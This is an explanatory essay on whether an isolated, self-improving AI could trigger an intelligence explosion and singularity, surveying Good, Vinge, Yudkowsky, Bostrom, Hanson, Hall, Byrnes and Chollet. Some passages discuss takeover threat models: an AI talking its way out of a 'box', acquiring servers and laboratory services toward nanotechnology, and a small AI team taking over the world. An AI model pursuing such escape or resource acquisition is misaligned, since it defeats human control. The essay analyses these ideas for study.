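# Could an Isolated AI That Improves Itself Cause a Technological Singularity?

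## What is being asked, and what "isolated" can mean

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI building better AI. A technological singularity is a break in human history caused by technological change too fast for people to foresee or control. Many writers expect an intelligence explosion to cause a singularity. In the usual account, an AI that is good enough at designing AI designs a better one, the better one does the same, and the AIs soon become far more capable than the people who built the first one.

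In that story, the AI soon improves itself without people or the outside world, but whether it could is an open question. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, asked whether the process could run in a sealed-off system or would need the internet, people or other AI agents. So far AI has improved inside organisations that hire researchers, buy chips and collect data, not on an isolated machine.

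### Where the terms come from

"Singularity" in this sense goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In an obituary memoir, *John von Neumann*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. The wording is Ulam's, and the passage does not mention machines more intelligent than people.

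The argument that machines designing better machines would lead to an "explosion" began with the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a research lecture for IBM, suggested that people could use a capable enough machine to design a better one, and that an explosion would then clearly follow. The argument got its standard form six years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines.

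The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge joined the two ideas in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay that did much to spread the word "singularity". He argued that intelligence greater than human would set off runaway progress, and he named that event the Singularity. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect essential. AI was only one of his four routes to it. The others were large computer networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain, so his argument did not depend on a machine working alone.

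The clearest version of the lone machine is the "seed AI", a term that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced. In the mailing-list message *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it either reached the limits of the available hardware or could build its own infrastructure, for which Yudkowsky had nanotechnology in mind.

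The current literature mostly uses the term "recursive self-improvement", but its meaning varies. Yampolskiy reserved it for a system that gets better at improving itself and that in theory escapes diminishing returns. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to any process in which AI helps to make better AI. Under his definition, people may do nearly all of the work or none of it, the AI may edit its own files or build a new system, and the gains may grow explosively or taper off. The broader definition is more useful because it leaves open the questions people disagree about.

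### How an AI model is made

An advanced AI model today is typically a large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the network in stages.

The first stage is pretraining, in which software feeds the network an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people, and has it predict each next fragment. After each batch, the software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right continuation more likely. Pretraining occupies large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use, so developers train it further on sample instructions with good answers, and on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score,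 called a reward, and training makes the successful behaviour more common. This is easiest where a program can check the result, as with a sum or software that has to pass a test.

The model is also only part of the product. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of research on self-improving AI, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) use "harness" for the software around a model: its memory, its tools and the workflows that let it act as an agent. An agent is a system that carries out long tasks in many steps, and a better harness can improve it without any change to the model's parameters.

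Ordinary research leads from one generation of models to the next. Someone has an idea for a different network design, a different mix of data or a cheaper training procedure, writes the code, and tries it on a small model. They then compare the result with the old method on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Ideas that pass go into the next big training run. The number of chips available limits both the size of that run and the number of experiments that come before it.

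*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might go from human level to superintelligence, gives rough yearly growth rates for three sources of AI progress. The computing power that a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on chips about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold, meaning that a given level of performance needs about a third as much computation each year. The product of the three is a little over 11, which the report rounds down to 10 and treats as quite uncertain. The report attributes the efficiency gains largely to many small changes that add up, with only a few breakthroughs such as a new network design.

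An AI could in principle take over any of these steps that happens on a computer: proposing a change, writing the code, running the experiment, inventing practice tasks, or grading the answers. AI has already done some of this. Ord's examples start in 2016, when researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks, and include an AI-designed method from 2022 for multiplying matrices, an operation that neural networks spend much of their time on. By 2026 AI was helping to write the code of new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. But making chips and paying for them are different jobs, and only the factor of 3 in the elevenfold yearly growth comes from software. An AI that could do only software research would have to find ideas much faster than people do just to keep up the present pace.

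### Three senses of "isolated"

An AI system can be isolated from data, from people or from new hardware, and arguments about isolated AI often shift from one of these meanings to another.

A system is *sealed from data* if no new information enters from outside. Two training methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues come close to this. In Absolute Zero, a model makes up reasoning tasks and tries to solve them, and a program checks its answers by running code. In R-Zero, training alternates between a Challenger that sets problems and a Solver that works on them. Neither method is given new teaching material, but both start from a model already pretrained on a great deal of human writing. Only the training is sealed, since people invented Absolute Zero, chose its starting model and judged whether the method worked.

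A system improves *without people* if humans do none of the work in the improvement loop. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a partial example. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of its versions, any of which can become the parent of a later one. No person has to suggest the changes, but *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) points out that the agent still depends on outside benchmarks and on criteria that people designed. A hypothetical laboratory in which AI systems also chose the research questions and wrote the tests would go further. It would work without people but could still get new data by reading new papers, searching the internet and ordering measurements from the physical world.

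The remaining sense is *on fixed hardware*, where the system gets no additional or better chips. The hardware can still be large, and a data centre with a hundred thousand chips counts as fixed if nobody adds to it. Suppose an AI company receives no new chips for a year but is otherwise not isolated, keeping its staff and its internet connection. If algorithmic efficiency kept improving at the threefold annual rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, the company's old chips would do the work of about three times as many by the end of the year. That is probably optimistic, since the rate comes from a period in which researchers had more chips to experiment with every year.

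The sense of "isolated" matters because evidence against one kind of isolation may not apply to another. Some experiments have found that models get worse over generations when developers train them on earlier models' output. This is a problem for a system sealed off from outside data, but it is weak evidence about an automated laboratory that can look things up. A chip shortage would hold that laboratory back, but it would also hold back one staffed by people, so it doesn't show that people are needed.

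Safety researchers also talk about isolating, or "boxing", an AI so that it can do no harm. Vinge already doubted that this would work, because he thought a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out. Whether an isolated machine could keep improving is a separate question, which depends on what it needs from outside.

### From self-improvement to a singularity

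Zhang and colleagues arrange the field's vocabulary as a causal chain: recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, an intelligence explosion is the process, and a singularity is the end state. Put like that, a singularity seems to follow as soon as an AI can improve itself. It takes at least five claims to get there:

1. An AI system improves itself.
2. The improvement makes further improvement easier.
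3. Progress accelerates as a result.
4. The acceleration turns into explosive growth.
5. Human history changes beyond recognition.

Self-improvement on its own is easy to achieve and doesn't necessarily lead to much. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster and is applied to its own code. As an illustration, the first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more rounds there would be nothing left to gain. This program is isolated in all three senses.

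For self-improvement to build on itself, the AI has to become better at making improvements, which is a different skill from doing its tasks well. Liu and colleagues describe two attempts to measure the difference. The first tested MetaRSI-v1, an AI research system that can update its own policies for improving itself. From the same starting point and with the same budget, the system gained 7.2 points in the second round with the updated policies and 4.9 points without them. Over five rounds, the total gains were 26.2 and 20.7 points. This looks like a real case of a system getting better at improving itself, although the comparison leaves out the resources used for the update. The second tested AIDE² by comparing a research agent it had discovered with the original improver. The two ended at about 0.780 and 0.782, so the test was inconclusive.

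Progress did not accelerate even in the successful case. Each further round of MetaRSI-v1 added less than the one before, with or without the update, probably because the easiest improvements are found first, as in other research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. It is above 1 when a small gain in research ability produces enough extra research to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next gain. Below 1, AI can still make research faster, but the speed-up doesn't sustain itself. A slowdown in one component may not determine whether the whole system accelerates. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* proposes that returns shrink at each level of a system, from its hardware to its master algorithm, but that gains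 at some thirty sublevels might multiply one another.

Being able to improve also does not mean being able to improve without limit. Suppose that people can eventually build an AI as intelligent as a human. That AI could then build another at the same level, but, as Hall observed in *Self-Improving AI* (2007), it does not follow that either the people or the AI could keep improving indefinitely.

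"Explosive" also needs a definition. The working definition in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is AI that develops more advanced AI, faster and better each time, so that capabilities grow exponentially. Exponential growth alone seems too weak a test. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power behind AI already grows exponentially, at about tenfold a year. They add that this might produce only steady gains in ability, if each gain takes many times more computation than the last. A stricter test is growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. The strictest is growth that, in a mathematical model, passes every finite level before some fixed date. Ord uses "singularity" only for this last kind, and doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to follow such a curve to the end.

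The claim about history concerns the world, so no measurement of an AI system can establish it. Genewein and colleagues caution that an AI far beyond human level would not necessarily be able to cure ageing or restore the climate. They also think that today's AI could reshape economies by becoming very cheap, even if the most advanced models stopped improving. If they are right, an intelligence explosion is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary to transform the world. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step in a causal chain leading to human extinction needs its own argument, and that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole chain.

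### The four positions

In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a single machine could improve itself into superintelligence, mostly by its own work. Hanson replied that intelligence grows in whole societies, where many parties make improvements and trade them, so no one machine is likely to get far ahead of the rest. The AI researchers Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster argue for "co-improvement", in which people and AI work together to improve AI and each other. A 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought examines whether AI systems could take over the work of an entire AI laboratory and speed up progress without people, even on fixed hardware.

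## The case that one machine could improve itself into superintelligence

In this debate, superintelligence means an intellect far beyond any person's in practically every field. The claim that one machine could become superintelligent mostly by its own work goes back to one paragraph by Good, and later writers have tried to supply what it leaves out.

### Good's premises and Chalmers's

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine, which outdoes people at every intellectual activity, could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Since people designed the ultraintelligent machine, a better designer should be able to produce something better than it. That successor would be a better designer again, so it should be able to produce a still better machine. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

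As Ord points out, this assumes that the design step works again and again. It also assumes that the gains don't shrink too fast. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself. After 25 generations, the latest machine is almost 11 times as capable as the first. If each percentage gain is instead half the previous one, no machine is ever more than about 21% more capable than the first. Good's premises are compatible with both outcomes.

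Good's argument also does not require a lone machine. Sienicki and Sienicki read Good as describing feedback in technological development, which could run through people, many AI agents and automated tests. His starting point, a machine that surpasses everybody at everything, may also be too demanding. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, considers it far stronger than necessary, because an AI might start improving itself long before it reached that level.

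In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) set out the argument in three steps. There will be AI of about human level, then AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, and then AI++, which is far more intelligent. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that might prevent it, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. According to an online summary of the paper, the first step might take centuries and the later ones decades, so even if the argument works, it does not establish a sudden intelligence explosion.

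For the step from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on what he calls an extendible method, which is one that people can keep improving. If they use one to build human-level AI, improving the method should give them something more intelligent than humans. *Extensibility argument for greater than human intelligence*, a short article on the forum LessWrong, gives programming as an example of such a method. Ordinary reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't do much to improve how it works.

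The argument depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++, because that step requires the same kind of gain many times over. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers called the key issue the "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The steady 10% gains above assume this thesis. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that defenders have not given such growth assumptions enough support. The thesis also needs a scale on which equal increases in intelligence are meaningful. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who reported on a talk by Chalmers for the IEET, an institute concerned with emerging technologies, complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++.

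### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky's paper treats the missing premise as a question of how much extra thinking an AI gets back, and how soon, when it invests its thinking in finding better algorithms, making itself faster or getting more hardware.

He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006. Because a small share of the neutrons came out with a delay, the neutron level doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for people to control. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

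For an AI, building chip factories is slow, like waiting for the delayed neutrons in a reactor, whereas rewriting code or renting servers brings gains almost at once. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 0.1% in an hour. If the AI can keep reinvesting the hourly gain, it ends the year with more than 6,000 times what it started with. The threshold for his k is 1, as it is for the reproduction number in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. That paper adds that a value above 1 amplifies small gains but does not by itself imply that capability will grow indefinitely.

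If returns are below a certain threshold, self-improvement stops, as it did with EURISKO, an early AI program that could revise its own rules of thumb. According to the website *Intelligence explosion*, the revised rules worked noticeably better and produced a few further improvements, but then progress stopped. If returns are only slightly above the threshold, AI gradually speeds up growth across the whole economy, a view that Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson. Yudkowsky expects returns well above the threshold, with short delays.

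### What human evolution suggests about returns

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is the evolution of the human brain. Our ancestors' brains grew roughly fourfold over about five million years. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the last, the later gains should have taken far longer. But the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took only about 1.8 million.

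Brains also grew as their design improved. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had stopped being worth the energy, a more efficient design should have led to a smaller brain. Because brains grew instead, Yudkowsky infers that better brain algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable.

He also argues from the arithmetic of natural selection. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and in a population of 500,000 it needs about 875 generations to do so. Mutations with much smaller benefits mostly disappear. If each improvement to the brain had brought far less benefit than the one before, the brain would have nearly stopped evolving.

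Natural selection shaped the brain from outside, through a process that stayed roughly the same, whereas a self-improving AI makes its own improvements and gets better at making them with each gain. Yudkowsky concludes that such an AI will either stall, because it is too weak to improve itself much without help, or start improving rapidly, with perhaps only a narrow range in between.

I would be wrong to call this a measurement, and Yudkowsky doesn't.

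Nobody knows how much cognition improved between any two fossils, and Yudkowsky grants that selection for intelligence probably intensified, so stronger selection may explain part of the progress. He also considers the objection that the big gains came from language, which let knowledge build up across people and generations and which a species can acquire only once. Hanson and the AI researcher François Chollet both consider this kind of shared knowledge very important. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only slightly past the threshold for sharing knowledge, since they can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another. He may be right, but fossils can't confirm it, because they record progress only up to the human level and his argument depends on progress beyond it.

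### Optimization power, recalcitrance and the crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the same problem as a ratio. The rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Optimization power, O, is the effort put into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance, R, is how much of that effort each further gain requires. At first the effort comes from the developers and the wider world, but a more capable system can do more of the work itself. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, describes Bostrom's "crossover" as the point at which much of the optimization power comes from the AI itself, after which he expects recursive self-improvement to set in.

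An example with made-up numbers shows how this works. A team puts in 10 units of effort a year, and the AI adds as many units as its capability score, which starts at 2. Raising the score by one point takes 5 units. In the first year, the total effort is 12 units, so the score rises by 2.4 points to 4.4. In the second year, the total is 14.4 units, and the score reaches 7.3. During the third year the score passes 10, and from then on the AI contributes more than the team.

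The score's growth from here depends on recalcitrance. The table shows the score at the end of each year if recalcitrance stays at 5, rises in proportion to the score, or falls in inverse proportion to it.

| Year | Constant recalcitrance | Rising recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 5.7 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 10.7 | 6.8 | 33.0 |
| 4 | 14.9 | 7.8 | 174.9 |
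| 5 | 19.9 | 8.7 | 3,408 |

With constant recalcitrance, total effort grows by 20% a year both before and after the crossover. With rising recalcitrance, the crossover comes in the seventh year, by which time the yearly gain has dropped from 2.4 points to about 0.8. Growth explodes only in the last column, where recalcitrance falls. An AI whose research output grew faster than its score would have much the same effect. Progress can therefore still be slow after the crossover, even though the AI is doing most of the work.

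Bostrom thought that AI might have very low recalcitrance, meaning that it might be very easy to improve. He wrote, in a passage quoted in a 2020 blog summary of *Superintelligence*, that if programmers lacked only one insight, the AI "might leapfrog from below to radically above human level". Spare hardware and plenty of ready-made text could also make early gains easy. A participant in the reading group objected that these are one-time gains that people had probably already used up, so the case for a fast takeoff had to rest on a huge increase in optimization power. The objection has become stronger for text, since today's models have already trained on so much of it.

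### Why one system might outrun the rest

High returns would not put one AI far ahead if everyone else enjoyed them too. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* states that, for one AI to get far ahead, self-improvement has to be the fastest route to progress. A project that could advance sooner by buying or copying what others had made would have good reason to stay connected to them.

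One reason to think an AI could improve itself into superintelligence alone is that it could think much faster than people. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky therefore considers it physically possible to think a million times faster than a human, which would fit a year of thinking into 31 seconds. Speed matters because many discoveries depend on earlier ones, so adding more researchers does little to hasten them. But a fast AI would still have to wait for experiments, and Yudkowsky expects better algorithms to matter more than speed.

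Copying is another advantage. A human expert takes decades to train, whereas an AI can pass on everything it has learned to as many copies as the hardware can run. Groups of people combine their knowledge much less well. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won an internet game against more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that large groups think inefficiently, though he later added that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' forum, which makes the evidence much weaker. From this and other inefficiencies, he guessed that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match the thinking that humanity actually devotes to AI research.

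The copies need hardware, and there might be plenty of it. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines the argument that cheap hardware will soon bring human-level AI, because programmers will probably find the software within two decades of getting enough processing power. If the software takes longer, hardware keeps getting cheaper. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year, then after a ten-year delay, the money that would have run one copy of the AI runs about 58. For this reason, Sandberg (2010) expected an early singularity to be slower and more predictable than a late one in *Why early singularities are softer*. However, spare hardware gives only a single boost, and the AI would need further improvements to keep accelerating after it had filled the available chips.

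Yudkowsky's AI works without people and mostly on existing hardware, but it isn't sealed off from the world. It can rent servers, use data that people have already collected and email orders to laboratories that make custom proteins. He compares it to a fast-thinking human civilization in a box with slow internet access. He also dismisses proofs that an isolated program can't improve much. Such a proof can define self-improvement as an increase in Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would reproduce the system, and show that in an isolated deterministic system this complexity grows only as the logarithm of time. Yudkowsky replies that an AI doesn't need more of such complexity to invent powerful technology.

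### An undiscovered algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) defends the old scenario of a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with little computing power builds a system that goes very quickly from unimpressive to superintelligent. He thinks a human-level AI could learn from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the computation that went into training large language models in 2022. He expects that going from the stage when hardly anyone takes the new method seriously to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years.

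His evidence is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain, which he describes as more or less one learning algorithm running across 100 million similar units. Its design has to be simple enough to fit into a fairly small genome. The same kind of brain went on to invent farming, science and computers without any redesign. So an algorithm that can do these things exists, and neuroscientists still don't know how it works.

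Self-improvement plays only a minor part in this scenario. People find the algorithm, and the machine then learns much as a person does, but faster and with more resources. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance is low, so growth can be very fast without a notable rise in optimization power. An AI that could do AI research might shorten the last stretch, but Byrnes thinks the critical part would be over by then, and he says Yudkowsky has overemphasized self-improvement. His essay therefore supports the claim that superintelligence could appear suddenly in one place much more than the claim that self-improvement would cause it.

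One machine could improve itself into superintelligence only if three things are true of algorithms. First, some algorithm must be able to reach and pass human-level intelligence on a few chips, which is plausible because the brain runs on about 20 watts. Second, finishing that algorithm must not take many large experiments. Third, its unfinished versions must be nearly useless, since otherwise other groups would adopt them and progress would spread out over time. The brain's existence is not evidence for the last two conditions.

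People also disagree about how far intelligence can rise above the human level. In the debate around *Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2*, one side holds that brains are already reasonably efficient and that progress is largely smooth. A critic replies that the same reasoning would have ruled out the human lead over chimpanzees. Another estimate in that debate is that software could improve 10- to 1,000-fold before slow and expensive hardware changes became necessary, with perhaps a hundredfold gain over 6 to 12 months, which would be very fast but not an explosion within days.

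### What language models count for

Large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots and agents, developed differently. Large companies built them with enormous numbers of chips, and much of the gain in efficiency came from many small changes. The models were useful long before anyone could call them superintelligent, and their usefulness attracted money and competitors. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that attempts to predict AI from the growth of computing power looked "entirely pointless", but the success of ever larger training runs is fairly direct evidence against that view. His scenario also had a self-improving AI learn to predict the structure of proteins and then build nanotechnology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem in 2020 without improving itself, and no such nanotechnology followed.

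Yudkowsky's paper allows for a start like this one. One possible trigger he lists is somebody using an unprecedented amount of computing power on algorithms that scale tolerably well. He also argues that an AI that needs a lot of hardware because its algorithms are poor has more to gain from better ones. On that view, better algorithms could free up much of the hardware in data centres full of inefficient language models, and the explosion may not have started yet. This answer is consistent, but it makes the view hard to test in advance.

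Byrnes answers that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm. They learn mostly by imitating human text, which quickly gives them impressive abilities but, he thinks, limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work its way up to human understanding, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself, and could then keep improving with little extra research. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that the long series of efficiency gains in language models, to the extent they are real, comes from the models' dependence on data and computing power and would not carry over to brain-like AI.

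He also expects language models to remain research aids, like search engines. That has become harder to believe now that AI helps write the code of new AI systems and runs experiments to improve them. But this work is still far short of his own test, which requires an AI to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help.

The most detailed criticism appears in the comments under *Foom and doom 1*, and it doesn't depend on language models reaching superintelligence. One commenter expects weaker versions of any new algorithm to come first, probably combined with language models and run on big clusters. On this view, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would train a less efficient system that automated large parts of AI research. Byrnes replies that a new approach will attract little notice until it can do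 things that language models can't, and that by then it will be nearly finished. Another participant supports him by pointing out that someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. I find the commenter's version more likely given how AI has developed so far, but neither side can identify the algorithm. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the algorithm was probably 5 to 25 years away.

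## The case that intelligence grows in societies, not in single machines

The commenter who answered Byrnes expected other groups to pick up a new algorithm while it was still half-finished. Several critics of the lone-machine story think that nearly all progress works like this. In their view, the self-improving system is a whole civilization, whose members make small improvements and pass them on. A machine cut off from it would fall behind because it could build only on its own improvements.

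### Many small innovations, widely shared

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson begins with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns tools that are unusually good for improving one another. It keeps the improved versions to itself, uses them to make still better ones, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asks what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The scenario in which a small team of AIs improves itself until it can take over the world is much the same, and he sees no reason to find it more believable.

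Hanson's real example was the American engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. It is hard to imagine a better head start, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools had never made the team extraordinarily productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubted that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up in a large community of people who make and use them.

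Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. The new tools didn't speed up his engineering enough to produce the next ones much sooner, whereas an AI would be improving the system that does the engineering. The distinction is fair and makes Engelbart's failure weak evidence about AI, but it doesn't answer the point about thousands of small insights.

By 2011, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, they had narrowed their disagreement. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a summary he wrote that week, Hanson said the key issue was how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into the design of minds are. If a few very powerful ones remain, the team that finds the first could use its AI to find the second before anyone else, and so on. If there are many small ones instead, no team can find more than a fraction of them, and everyone does best by copying.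 The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, with many more people undecided.

Hanson's main evidence was that most of the value in economic and technical innovation comes from many small advances. Intelligence covers practically every mental task, so he saw no reason for it to be an exception. He also pointed to Doug Lenat, whose self-revising program EURISKO had stalled. Lenat concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge and set out to supply that knowledge in a new system called Cyc. Hanson admitted that Cyc still didn't learn fast.

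The best counterexample is our own species. Humans dominate chimpanzees completely, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that a better brain design can make an enormous difference. Hanson attributed it to shared culture, which brings little benefit until a species has enough of it, so a modest difference in brains could have produced a huge difference in results. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* doubted that a hundred times as many humans had accumulated thought a hundred times as fast. Only one species has crossed this threshold, so its history fits either explanation.

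Small innovations also have to spread between teams, or the team that produces the most will pull ahead. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard for AIs to share what they had learned, because two AIs of different designs would each form their own concept of something like an apple. He thought it would usually be easier for a new system to learn everything again. Hanson replied that commercial software tends to settle on common standards, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share improvements.

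Hanson has turned out to be closer to the truth. Developers now routinely train one language model on text that another has written, a method called distillation, and it works even when the two networks have different designs. For example, the small model DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B learned to reason from the output of the far larger DeepSeek-R1. But distillation requires access to the other model's output, so a project that kept its best model secret could still keep its lead.

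Hanson considers such secrecy unlikely to last. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), he gave much less than a 1% chance to a scenario in which one AI races ahead and its goals change radically along the way. Sudden large advances are rare, as are advances that improve abilities of all kinds and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time, and he expects all three together to be rarer still. But the three may not be independent, because a company would have the most reason to hide an advance that sped up all of its research.

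A reader of the 2011 summary raised a different objection. Suppose that insights are small, but that the first AI to surpass the best human researcher finds 10 or 100 times as many of them each week. In a field of 10,000 equally good researchers, even an AI that finds 100 times as many would add only 1% to the total, but a hundred copies of it would double the field's output. The size of the lead therefore depends heavily on how many copies a project can run and whether its rivals have similar AIs.

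These arguments are compatible with rapid growth. Hanson said in the 2011 debate that growth could be very fast on a world scale, and that the question was "how local will it be". He argues against an explosion inside one small project, but his argument allows for one across a world economy full of AIs.

### Why a lone machine might do better to trade

In a 2007 article, J. Storrs Hall gave a reason why a single mind might stop improving. Every learner needs some bias about which patterns to expect, because without one it would learn far too slowly. A mind with the wrong bias can get stuck. Scientists get stuck too, but they don't all have the same bias, so someone like Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift against geological orthodoxy, can eventually help the others make progress again. Hall saw no upper limit on what a scientific community can learn. He concluded that self-improvement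 could continue without limit only once there was a whole community of AIs as capable as research scientists, and that any takeoff would therefore be slower than people had imagined.

He added an economic argument in *Singularity, part 3*, an essay for the Foresight Institute, in 2009. An AI has limited resources, and it can put them into improving itself or into earning money and buying improvements from others. Hall estimated that about 30,000 people in the United States worked in fields related to cognitive science. He assumed that together they improved the models of the mind at the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing power, which he took to be roughly 60% a year. Each researcher's share is then

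$$\frac{0.6}{30{,}000} = 0.00002,$$

or 0.002% a year. An AI with the ability of one human researcher would improve itself by about that much if it worked alone full-time. It would do far better to hire itself out as an accountant and buy new hardware every year with its salary. Even if the field had needed only 300 researchers to keep up its pace, working alone would bring the AI just 0.2% a year.

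Hall argued that a lone AI could not count on catching up later as it became more capable, because everyone else's technology would also improve. When human-level AI becomes cheaper than human labour, more minds will work on AI and computer hardware. The AI may get better at designing chips, but Intel will too, so the AI should keep buying chips from Intel.

The weakest assumption is that the AI is worth one researcher. One of the first commenters on the essay objected that a computer would have large advantages in speed and memory even if it started at a human level. An AI that did the work of 30,000 researchers would match the whole field. Hall could answer that its competitors would soon have such AIs too, but that requires being able to buy or copy them, which they can't do in Yudkowsky's scenario. A lone machine could also keep improving for decades even if the market improved faster,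 although nobody would have much reason to build one.

Hall expected a different feedback loop, driven by money. He described it in a comment on Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, which quotes Hanson's later arguments against a local explosion. In his example, the Wright brothers' flights in France persuaded people that aeroplanes worked, money and talent poured into aviation, and by the end of the 1920s Pan American was flying scheduled international routes. Hall thought something similar was beginning to happen in AI, and the rapid growth in spending on AI chips has proved him right. This loop needs investors and customers as well as clever machines.

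### Chollet on intelligence outside the brain

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, took the argument further in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which argues that intelligence depends on its situation and is mostly stored outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded.

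Chollet began by denying that general intelligence exists. The "no free lunch" theorem implies that no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems. He wrote that a human brain is good at the problems of being human and might not survive for long in the body of an octopus.

Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without any patterns, and ours is full of them. He illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, a way to predict the next flip of a coin whose bias nobody knows. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives heads a probability of

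$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

Laplace's rule starts by giving heads a probability of one half. After four heads and no tails it gives 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about two thirds. A method that always gives heads a probability of 73% does slightly better on a coin with that bias and worse on most others. Laplace's rule soon adapts to any fixed bias, but it can't detect a simple alternation of heads and tails, which a person would spot at once. So some learners are more general than others in our world, and nothing in the theorem implies that humans are the most general.

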